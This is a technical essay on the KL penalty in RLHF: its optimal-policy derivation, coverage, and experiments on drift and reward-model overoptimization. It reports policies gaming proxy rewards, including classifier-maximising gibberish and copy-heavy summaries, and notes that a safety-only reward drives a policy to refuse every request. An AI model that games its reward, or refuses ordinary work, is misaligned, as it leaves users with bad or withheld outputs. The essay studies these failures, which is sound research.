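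Taken literally, all-policy coverage is hopeless for real text. There are more than 10¹¹² possible 24-token continuations, so at least one has a probability below 10⁻¹¹². A policy that always gave that continuation would have a ratio above 10¹¹².

These ratios treat each response as unrelated to every other, whereas a reward model generalizes. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability*, therefore define coverage relative to the set of reward functions that the learner considers possible. For any two of these functions, f and g, they ask how far the two can disagree about a response if they nearly agree on the data:

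D²(x, y) = max over f and g of (f(x, y) − g(x, y))² / E_ref[(f − g)²]

All-policy coverage is the largest D² over all prompts and responses, and single-policy coverage is the average D² over the optimal policy's responses. If any rewards are possible, D² is 2.6 for B and 100 for C, the same as the ratios above. If the learner instead knows that the reward is some multiple of a feature equal to 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, D² for B falls to 4 / (0.60 × 1 + 0.39 × 4), or 1.9. D² for C falls to zero because every candidate function gives C the same reward, so the learner needs no comparisons involving C. These reductions help only if the assumption about the feature is true.

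### How rare responses come to be overrated

Suppose we draw 100 pairs from the reference policy in the running example. On average they divide as follows.

| Pair | Expected number |
|---|---|
| A against B | 46.8 |
| A against C | 1.2 |
| B against C | 0.8 |
| The same response twice | 51.2 |

About 47 comparisons inform the estimated gap between A and B, which gives it a standard error of roughly 0.33 around the true value of 1. The estimate for C rests on about two comparisons. C's opponent is A 61% of the time and B 39% of the time, so C wins a comparison with probability

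0.61 × 0.27 + 0.39 × 0.12 = 0.21

and wins two out of two with probability 0.21², or about 4%. When that happens, maximum likelihood has no finite answer, since raising the score of C always makes the recorded wins more probable. In practice, developers stop the fitting early or penalize extreme scores, which leaves C with a finite score that is still much too high.

A 4% chance matters because a dataset contains many rare responses. If 50 responses as poor as C each appear in two comparisons, the chance that at least one of them wins both is about 90%. Training searches for the highest-scoring responses, so it tends to find those that won by chance. Rare responses that lose by chance do less damage because the policy keeps avoiding them. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* also attributes the usual failure of offline learning to the learner's inability to explore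 and its tendency to overestimate future rewards.

Collecting more data from the same policy still leaves rarer responses poorly covered. With 10,000 pairs, C would appear in about 198 informative comparisons, and its score would be fairly accurate. But a response with a probability of 0.0001 would appear in only about two, and language models can produce a great many responses that rare.

### Collecting new labels as the policy changes

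New labels correct such mistakes directly. Suppose the reward model overrates C, and training produces a policy that gives response C half the time. Of the next 100 pairs sampled from that policy, about 50 will compare C with A or B, and C should lose about 79% of those comparisons. Refitting the reward model on these labels removes C's inflated score.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that collecting new labels on the current policy's responses can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences and policies that depend on known features in a simple way. For a learner limited to samples from the starting policy, the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε² in the worst case. With repeated DPO on the current policy's responses, it grows only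 as ln(1/ε), provided each round of new labels is large enough. Each update brings the policy closer to the target, so the next round of responses covers the target better.

Ziegler and colleagues ran an early experiment on this question in 2019. In the offline version, the reward model learned only from samples of the original language model. In the online version, they kept collecting labels on the current policy's samples and retrained the reward model 19 times. When each version used 60,000 labels, people preferred the online model's summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, or 64% according to its results table. They preferred its summaries of news articles 65% of the time. For continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, with 5,000 labels, the two versions were practically tied, perhaps because the style tasks needed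 so little data.

The summarization results are noisy. On TL;DR, the online model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which suggests that chance differences between training runs were large. Online collection also caused practical problems. A bug in any part of the system stopped all of it, and by the time the team identified a careless labeler, some of that person's judgments had already entered training. Ziegler and colleagues recommended a compromise: collecting a batch of labels, training the policy with the reward model frozen, and then collecting another batch of labels on the new policy's outputs.

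In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 comparisons, one per prompt. The offline method drew every pair of responses from the starting model. A periodic method retrained after every 25,600 comparisons, and an online method updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64. The most effective method also chose which responses to compare. It sampled 16 responses to each prompt, had 100 small reward networks predict the winner of each possible pair, and requested a label for the pair on which their predictions varied most. All the alternatives beat offline training at the same number of labels, and the most effective one needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline result with 200,000.

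That tenfold saving comes partly from fresh labels and partly from the choice of pairs and a change to the update rule that kept online training from collapsing. The labels were simulated by a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, and the same reward model judged the final models. Human labelers may be less consistent, and a simulation would not reproduce the trouble Ziegler and colleagues had with quality control. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at one million labels, but that figure comes from extending fitted curves well beyond the data.

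## The KL penalty: objective, solution and purposes

When nobody collects new labels, the usual safeguard against overrated responses is to keep the trained policy close to the reference policy. The penalized objective subtracts the KL divergence, weighted by β, from the expected reward:

J_β(π) = E_π[r*(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The true reward is unknown, so training uses the reward model r̂ in its place. The algebra below holds for any reward function r. During training, Ziegler and colleagues apply the penalty to each sampled response by replacing its score with

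R(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The average of R over the policy's own responses equals the penalized objective. Unlike an ordinary reward, R depends on the policy, and a response's R falls as the policy gives that response more often.

The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses.

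### Deriving the best policy

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. Written as a sum over responses, the objective is

J_β(π) = Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − β log (π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), both terms fit inside one logarithm:

J_β(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominators need not add up to 1. Call their sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper policy:

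π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Replacing the denominator with Z × π*(y) gives

J_β(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best policy, its penalized value is β log Z, and any other policy's value is lower by exactly β KL(π‖π*). Xiong and colleagues use this identity to measure the error of policies trained on an estimated reward.

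In the running example with β = 1, the weights are 0.60 × e = 1.63 for A, 0.39 × e² = 2.88 for B and 0.01 for C. They add up to 4.52, and dividing each by that sum gives the second row of this table.

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.009 | 1.41 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.002 | 1.63 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.0004 | 1.83 | 0.41 |
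| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.00 | 0.94 |

At β = 1, always answering B has a penalized value of 2 − 0.94 = 1.06, while the best policy, π*, has a value of ln 4.52 = 1.51. The difference is 0.45, which equals ln(1/0.64), the divergence of "always B" from π*, consistent with the loss identity.

At the optimum, every response has the same penalized score R. The score is 2 − ln(0.637/0.39) for B and 1 − ln(0.361/0.60) for A. Both equal 1.51, and so does the score for C. Moving probability from one response to another therefore does not improve the objective. Rearranging the same equation expresses the reward in terms of the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, and DPO starts from this expression.

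Comparing two responses removes Z:

π*(B) / π*(A) = [π_ref(B) / π_ref(A)] × exp((r(B) − r(A)) / β)

The rewards enter the formula only through their gap, so the constant that comparisons cannot determine has no effect. At β = 1, the last factor equals the Bradley–Terry odds that people prefer B to A, about 2.7 to 1. As *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* points out, the solution only reweights responses that the reference policy already gives, so a response with zero probability under that policy stays at zero.

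Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over all possible strings. Generating from π* one token at a time is no easier, because the right weight for a token depends on the average of exp(r/β) over every way the reference policy might finish the text. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) computes such averages by working backward from the last token, but only when each token's probability and reward depend on nothing earlier than the previous token. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting them by exp(r/β). After training on two million continuations, their policies fell well short of this optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. At large divergences, they could not draw enough samples to make the estimate.

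### A budget instead of a penalty

One could instead set a limit on the divergence and maximize the expected reward within it:

maximize E_π[r] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ Δ

The two problems are linked by the Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier β:

E_π[r] − β (KL(π‖π_ref) − Δ)

For a fixed β, the term βΔ is constant, so maximizing this expression gives π* again. If π* has divergence Δ, it also solves the problem with a divergence budget of Δ. A policy with a higher expected reward and no more divergence would have a higher penalized value than π*, which is impossible because π* maximizes that value.

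Conversely, a budget determines β. Lowering β in the running example raises the divergence steadily from 0 toward 0.94 nats. A budget of 0.2 nats corresponds to a β of about 0.78 and an expected reward of 1.70. A budget above 0.94 nats has no effect, because always answering B already satisfies it. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in general, the solution is unique and has the exponential form, with an exponent set by the budget.

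At the optimum, a small increase in the KL budget raises the expected reward by about β per nat. The first nats raise it the most. Near the reference policy, the gain in reward is roughly √(2 × V × KL), where V is the variance of the reward under the reference policy, so quadrupling the divergence only doubles the gain. In the example, V is 0.26, and at β = 1 the approximation gives a gain of 0.25, very close to the true gain.

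With many prompts, a single β corresponds to a budget on the divergence averaged over prompts. The policy moves furthest from the reference on prompts where scores differ a lot, and matches the reference where all responses score the same. Yang and colleagues set the same budget for every prompt, which would require a different β for each prompt.

Yang and colleagues also show that any near-optimal policy within the budget must be close to π*. If its expected reward is within ε of the best, its divergence from π* is at most ε/β. This helps to explain the success of best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. They prove that for long outputs, with N = exp(Δ), best-of-N nearly matches π* in both expected reward and distribution. The proof assumes that tokens are independent and that each contributes separately to the reward,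 which is not true of ordinary text.

Ziegler and colleagues had a practical reason to aim for a divergence instead of fixing β. Training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β as training went on:

e_t = (KL_t − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

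β_{t+1} = β_t × (1 + 0.1 × e_t)

The target was 10 nats for the positive-sentiment task and 6 nats for vividly descriptive text. With the 10-nat target, a policy at 11 nats has an error of 0.1, so β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. Doubling β therefore takes at least 35 updates, which prevents a noisy estimate of the divergence from causing a sudden change. The rule also lowers β when the divergence is below the target, so it steers the divergence toward the target from either side. For summarization, β was fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

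### From language drift to the KL penalty

Researchers first added such penalties to sequence models because training on a reward alone damaged what the models had learned from data. In dialogue agents, this damage became known as language drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal et al., 2020) describes agents that learn from human text and then slowly lose the grammar and meanings of ordinary language when they are rewarded only for completing a task.

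The mathematics came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes a reward while staying close to a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to a network that had learned to write melodies by predicting the next note. Jaques and colleagues rewarded the network for following rules of music theory and penalized divergence from a fixed copy of the original network. Earlier work had used the pretrained network only as a starting point, so reinforcement learning could overwrite what it had learned. Jaques and colleagues wanted to keep that knowledge because their rules described good music only incompletely, while a network trained on the data alone produced tunes that wandered.

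They also tried a simpler method, which adds only the log probability under the original network to the reward. The KL penalty contains that term and one more:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log π_ref(y)] + H(π), where H(π) = −E_π[log π(y)]

The first term favors responses that are probable under the reference policy. H(π) is the entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. Without the entropy term, the best policy is deterministic.

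*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) tested a reward that included a language model's log probability, without the entropy term. This preserved grammar to some extent, but the words lost their original meanings, and the agents overused the most common grammatical words. Preserving the meanings required an additional training signal that tied the words to images. A language model's probabilities are a better guide to whether text looks normal than to whether it has kept its meaning.

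Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) brought the penalty to the offline setting in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained chatbots on a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges between people and earlier bots, with rewards for signs of enjoyment such as cheerful replies and long conversations. A learner tends to overrate actions it has rarely seen, and they argued that a penalty for diverging from a pretrained model counters this by steering the learner back to actions the data probably contain. The penalized bots wrote more plausible text and received higher ratings than bots trained without the penalty, although their quality ratings were no better than those of the pretrained model. Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from these two projects.

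### Three kinds of drift

Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the penalty: to keep the policy where the reward model is valid, to preserve variety, and to protect qualities that the labelers were not asked to judge.

**Drift toward overrated responses.** The penalty raises the score that a rare, poorly tested response needs before the trained policy will give it often. For the trained policy to give C as often as B, the reward model would have to score C above B by β ln(0.39/0.01), or about 3.7β. C, whose true reward is 0, would therefore need a score of 5.7 at β = 1 but only 2.4 at β = 0.1. The protection weakens as β falls, and it depends on how rare a response is under the reference policy, regardless of whether the dataset contains comparisons of it.

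The KL penalty helps preserve variety in the policy's responses. Without it, a policy that maximizes expected reward gives only the highest-scoring response, even if every score is correct. If the top two responses had rewards of 2.00 and 1.99, their probabilities would be 1 and 0. With the penalty at β = 1, the ratio of their probabilities stays almost the same as under the reference policy.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that the penalty only opposes a pressure created by the objective, so developers have to tune β to balance the two. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. In the running example, A would get a probability of one third, B two thirds and C zero. But the method needs absolute rewards. Adding 100 to all three rewards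 would make the probabilities nearly equal, even though it would not change how the outcomes compare. The method therefore suits tasks where the reward has a natural zero, such as those with checked answers, better than preference data.

A small β can also reduce variety because a real network cannot represent every policy, although the formula for π* assumes that it can. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network can represent only two policies, a varied one that is valid 99% of the time with a divergence of 1 nat, and a narrow one that is always valid with a divergence of 5 nats. Their penalized values are 0.99 − β and 1 − 5β, so the narrow policy has the higher value whenever β is below 0.0025. If β is small enough, a policy that is only slightly more valid has the higher value, however much less varied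 it is.

**Loss of qualities nobody scored.** In the style experiments, people judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, and they describe it as part of the definition of the task. By the odds formula, two equally cheerful continuations have equal rewards, so their relative frequency is the same under π* as under the reference policy. If the reference policy produces a coherent continuation 100 times as often as an equally cheerful incoherent one, so does π*. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a reward for safety. A policy that maximizes it tends to refuse every request, because the reward includes nothing for being useful.

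The reward also doesn't measure a model's abilities on other tasks. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that how much a model forgets its earlier skills depends on its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, and not on the training algorithm. The evidence comes from moderately sized language models and toy models, and the paper does not explain the mechanism.

The penalty does not depend on whether a change is good or bad. Replacing a greeting with a rarer one can incur as large a penalty as replacing a true statement with a false one. The penalty protects qualities that the reward does not score only to the extent that the reference policy has them, and it also preserves that policy's unscored faults.

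### The solution as a Bayesian update

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the weight of the evidence for each response, and π* is the posterior.

Subtracting a constant from all rewards so that the highest is zero makes the analogy concrete and leaves π* unchanged. Then exp(r(y)/β) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability that a response is acceptable. In the running example at β = 1, the acceptance probabilities are 1 for B, 0.37 for A and 0.14 for C. If we draw responses from the reference policy until one is accepted, the accepted response follows π* exactly. Each draw has a 0.61 probability of being accepted and a 0.39 probability of being an accepted B, so B makes up 64% of accepted responses.

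By the loss identity, maximizing J_β is the same as minimizing KL(π‖π*), so training a model toward π* is a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a family of distributions for the closest one. Korbak and colleagues value this reading because it separates the mistake of choosing the wrong target, for example by fitting a poor reward model, from that of approximating the right target badly. On this reading, discarding bad samples at the time of use and fine-tuning the model are two ways to reach the same posterior.

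They go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this problem. Maximizing reward without the KL term makes a model degenerate, while related methods that minimize divergence from a target distribution work about as well as RLHF and are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the KL term prevents collapse, but weaker evidence against the reward-based description of RLHF, because the reward-based and divergence-based descriptions have the same optimum.

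The Bayesian interpretation does not determine β. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 squares the weight of the evidence, which is equivalent to updating on the same evidence twice. This would violate Bayes' rule for real observations, but β is a setting and the formula allows either value. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on choosing β. They also note that it does not yet explain why expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence throughout RLHF training. The approximation for small budgets predicts that pattern near the reference policy, but only for optimal policies.

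A more basic objection is that users often want the single best answer. Someone who asks for a translation doesn't want a second-best one drawn at random, and if variety matters, developers could include it in the reward. Korbak and colleagues accept that there is a case for seeking the single best answer in tasks such as translation and summarization, but reply that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, which is fairly well calibrated in larger models. They add that a model's most probable output is often poor, and that methods that use the whole distribution, such as sampling several solutions to a problem and taking the most common answer, often do better.

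The reply shows that a distribution is useful, but not that π* is the right one. The most probable output can also differ from the one with the highest reward. In the running example, anyone who knew the true rewards would always answer B, and giving A 36% of the answers would only lower the average reward. Keeping some probability on A is easier to justify when the scores are estimates, because the highest-scoring response may not be the best.

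### Penalizing the divergence in the other direction

The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is known as the reverse KL, and the alternative, KL(π_ref‖π), as the forward KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the objective for each, and the two differ only in the KL term.

The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), rules out responses that the reference policy never gives, but it penalizes dropping responses only lightly. Always answering B drops 61% of what the reference policy produces, and the penalty is 0.94 nats. The reverse divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), is infinite if the policy drops any response that the reference policy gives, but it penalizes new responses lightly. If a policy follows the reference half the time and otherwise gives an answer the reference never gives, the reverse divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

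The solution changes too. With KL(π_ref‖π) as the penalty, setting the derivative for each response to a common value λ gives

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The running example shows the difference between the two solutions.

| β | A, with KL(π‖π_ref) | A, with KL(π_ref‖π) | C, with KL(π‖π_ref) | C, with KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
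| 1 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0005 |

As β falls, the probability of worse responses shrinks exponentially under the usual penalty, but only in proportion to β under the alternative, KL(π_ref‖π). The policy can still collapse onto the best response under the alternative. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that all other responses then have a combined probability of at most β(1 − π_ref(best))/gap, where gap is the difference between the best reward and the next best. At β = 0.1, this bound is 0.061 in the example, and the actual probability is 0.058.

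A policy that can still give every response the reference policy gives can also repeat its mistakes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the best policy under either KL penalty still makes some errors. For example, if the reference policy answers correctly half the time, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and β = 0.1, the best policy errs about once in 22,000 answers with KL(π‖π_ref) and once in 21 with KL(π_ref‖π).

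Experiments give some support to each choice. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, continued training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model under the usual penalty and measured both divergences after 100 steps. Raising β sharply reduced KL(π‖π_ref) but had much less effect on KL(π_ref‖π), which suggests that the model was still losing solution methods it had once used. However, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two penalties on a smaller model and found KL(π‖π_ref) better for mathematics, probably because KL(π_ref‖π) kept more randomness than the task needed.

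The direction of the KL also affects what one can conclude about language drift. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning and are rewarded only if a program finds their final answer correct. Sullivan and Koller define drift as KL(human language‖model). They prove that supervised fine-tuning limits drift but this training does not, because its reward doesn't depend on the reasoning text. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest achievable reward, and conclude that keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance.

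That conclusion depends on the direction of the divergence. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that never does has an infinite KL(human language‖model), even if its reasoning reads as well as before. If a tenth of human solutions were correct and a model copied only those, KL(model‖human language) would be ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Sullivan and Koller recognize that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, and they do not establish how much drift practical training needs.

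KL(π_ref‖π) can be estimated from a fixed dataset of the reference policy's responses because it is an average over such responses. Since π_ref does not change, reducing this KL amounts to raising the average log probability of those responses, as in supervised fine-tuning. Estimating KL(π‖π_ref) requires either importance weights or fresh samples from the trained policy, though fresh samples take only computation and need no human labels. The estimate of KL(π_ref‖π) from stored responses can also be badly wrong. If the policy gives C zero probability, the true KL is infinite, but the estimate can be finite if the dataset happens to contain no C.

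In *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (May 2026), Zhao, Ji and colleagues worked out how much data this version of the problem requires. Their learner receives noisy numeric rewards between 0 and 1 for the reference policy's actions. It forms pessimistic reward estimates, then finds the best policy under the KL(π_ref‖π) penalty. They prove that the number of observations needed for an error of ε in the penalized objective grows as 1/ε if the data cover the optimal policy. The best earlier bound grew as 1/ε² and required coverage of many more policies.

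Older proof techniques would have introduced a factor of one over the smallest reference probability, which is extremely large for text. The new proof avoids this factor by using the pessimistic estimates directly. Zhao and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the 1/ε rate, and that the required number of samples returns to 1/ε² as β becomes small. It is still unknown whether the bound depends on coverage more heavily than necessary.

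The theorem assumes that the reference policy gives every action some probability, because KL(π_ref‖π) does little to discourage actions outside the data. Moving a small share p of the probability to such an action increases the penalty by about βp, while the reward could rise by as much as p. If β is below 1, the move may be worthwhile, but whether it is cannot be determined from the data. Zhao and colleagues suggest restricting the policy to actions that the reference policy takes, which KL(π‖π_ref) does automatically. Their results also concern numeric rewards, so they do not yet cover learning from human comparisons.

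## How well the KL penalty limits drift in experiments

Researchers use "drift" to mean a rise in the measured KL from the reference policy, the loss of abilities the model had before training, or a fall in the true quality of its answers. In experiments, the penalty usually limits the measured KL. It limits the other two much less reliably, and the best-known study found that it did no more for true quality than stopping training early.

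### Samples from a model trained without the penalty

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative, and used its log odds as the reward for a policy that continued excerpts from books. When they left out the KL penalty, the policy reached a reward of about 8, meaning the classifier gave its text a 99.97% chance of being positive. The text was gibberish, with phrases such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and the published samples repeat the same string for every excerpt.

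Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus made the samples vary, but they were still gibberish and scored just as high. This suggests that the penalty keeps text readable through its other term, which favors text that is probable under the reference policy.

A model can stay close to natural language and still produce bad text. In the same project, a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the model toward the lowest-rated text while keeping it readable. Because the instructions told labelers to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, the model soon produced only such text, even when the prompt was innocent.

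The penalty also did not correct for labelers' shortcuts. With the penalty on and no such error, the summarization models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. The researchers had wanted a different kind of summary, but copying did improve accuracy. Of 30 summaries checked for each task, 26 were accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 6 for the original model on each task.

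### Overoptimization in the running example

Suppose the reward model scores A and B correctly, at 1 and 2, but gives C a score of 3 when its true reward is 0. The formula for the best penalized policy then gives these results.

| β | KL from reference (nats) | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.99 | 1.58 |
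| 0.3 | 1.62 | 2.37 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 4.59 | 3.00 | 0.004 |

At first the policy mostly moves probability from A to B, which raises both the reward model's score and the true reward. As β falls further, the policy puts most of its probability on C. The reward model's score then keeps rising while the true reward collapses, which is overoptimization.

### Measuring overoptimization with a known standard

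Measuring a model's true quality throughout training would take a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the true reward. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

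The proxy score kept climbing as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL, and let a and b be constants fitted to each set-up. The change in the gold score followed one of two curves:

- best-of-N sampling: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets the later decline. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score under reinforcement learning would be 1.0 above its starting value at a KL divergence of 1 nat, peak at 1.79 above it near 20 nats, and return to it at 148 nats.

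Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data for N up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. Their formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope becomes infinite there.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimization. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline after the peak mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep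 rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Lambert describes the same pattern as typical of RLHF in practice, where the training reward climbs while other evaluations peak and then decline.

### Does the penalty improve the trade-off?

Almost all of these reinforcement learning runs had no explicit KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty while keeping the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. Without a penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and with a strong penalty it leveled off. But the penalty did not change the gold score at any given KL, so they call its effect on the gold score "akin to early stopping".

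Penalized runs reached a higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence. This fits the theory, since the optimal penalized policy has the highest proxy reward possible for its divergence. The theory does not guarantee the same for the gold reward, because training never uses it. In this experiment, the extra proxy reward came with no measurable increase in gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two.

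Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on the training settings. They trained with PPO, which also discourages large moves away from a recent copy of the policy, so it limited drift somewhat even in the runs without a KL penalty. A gold reward model also cannot reproduce errors that come from the labelers, such as a preference for copied sentences.

Early stopping helps if the developer knows when to stop, but a developer with only a proxy reward cannot see the gold reward curve. No single KL value is safe for every method, because reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement and also overoptimized at a higher KL. A change of wording that affects neither the proxy nor the gold reward can raise the KL, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially and raise the KL only slightly.

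### How much divergence a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule linking their curves to the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

Once K is well above log M, a larger budget lets the policy exploit errors more but adds no information about what is good.

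Their theoretical model treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On its own, a KL budget of K limits the gain to σ√(2K), the same square-root pattern that holds near the reference policy. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. If all 2M responses suit the prompt, picking the best one gains at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)). That is 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 38%.

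In the experiments, a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled up to 300,000 pairs, and the proxy reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold reward. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N sampling and a reweighting of the reference policy, so they did not test a network trained by reinforcement learning. Their theory also leaves out a reward model's ability to generalize between similar responses. The result is more useful for judging how slowly the KL budget should grow with the amount of data than for choosing its exact value.

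### The same pattern in DPO and related methods

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it overoptimizes too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They compared DPO with IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 as a judge to measure how often the model's summaries beat those in the dataset.

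Win rates rose and then fell as the KL increased for all three methods. Runs with a small β, which allows more divergence, did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model reached much higher KL values and overoptimized almost at once. IPO kept the KL lower at the same β, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in √KL, the form they had used for best-of-N, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but not one particular formula. Rafailov and colleagues also found almost no relation between how accurately a DPO or SLiC model classified preferences and how often its summaries won, so developers cannot use that accuracy to find the peak.

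### Reasoning models trained with no penalty

Since 2025, some developers have dropped the penalty when training models to solve problems with checkable answers. *DAPO* (2025) is an influential example. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a program marks them right or wrong. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. It skips questions where the answers are all right or all wrong, because every answer then has the same score. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the penalty.

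DAPO still limits how fast the policy changes. It compares each token's probability with that under a recent copy of the policy, and stops rewarding increases beyond a set ratio, which *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) gives as 1.28. This limits each update but not the total drift from the original model, because changes compound. Ten updates that each raised a token's probability by 28% would multiply it by almost 12.

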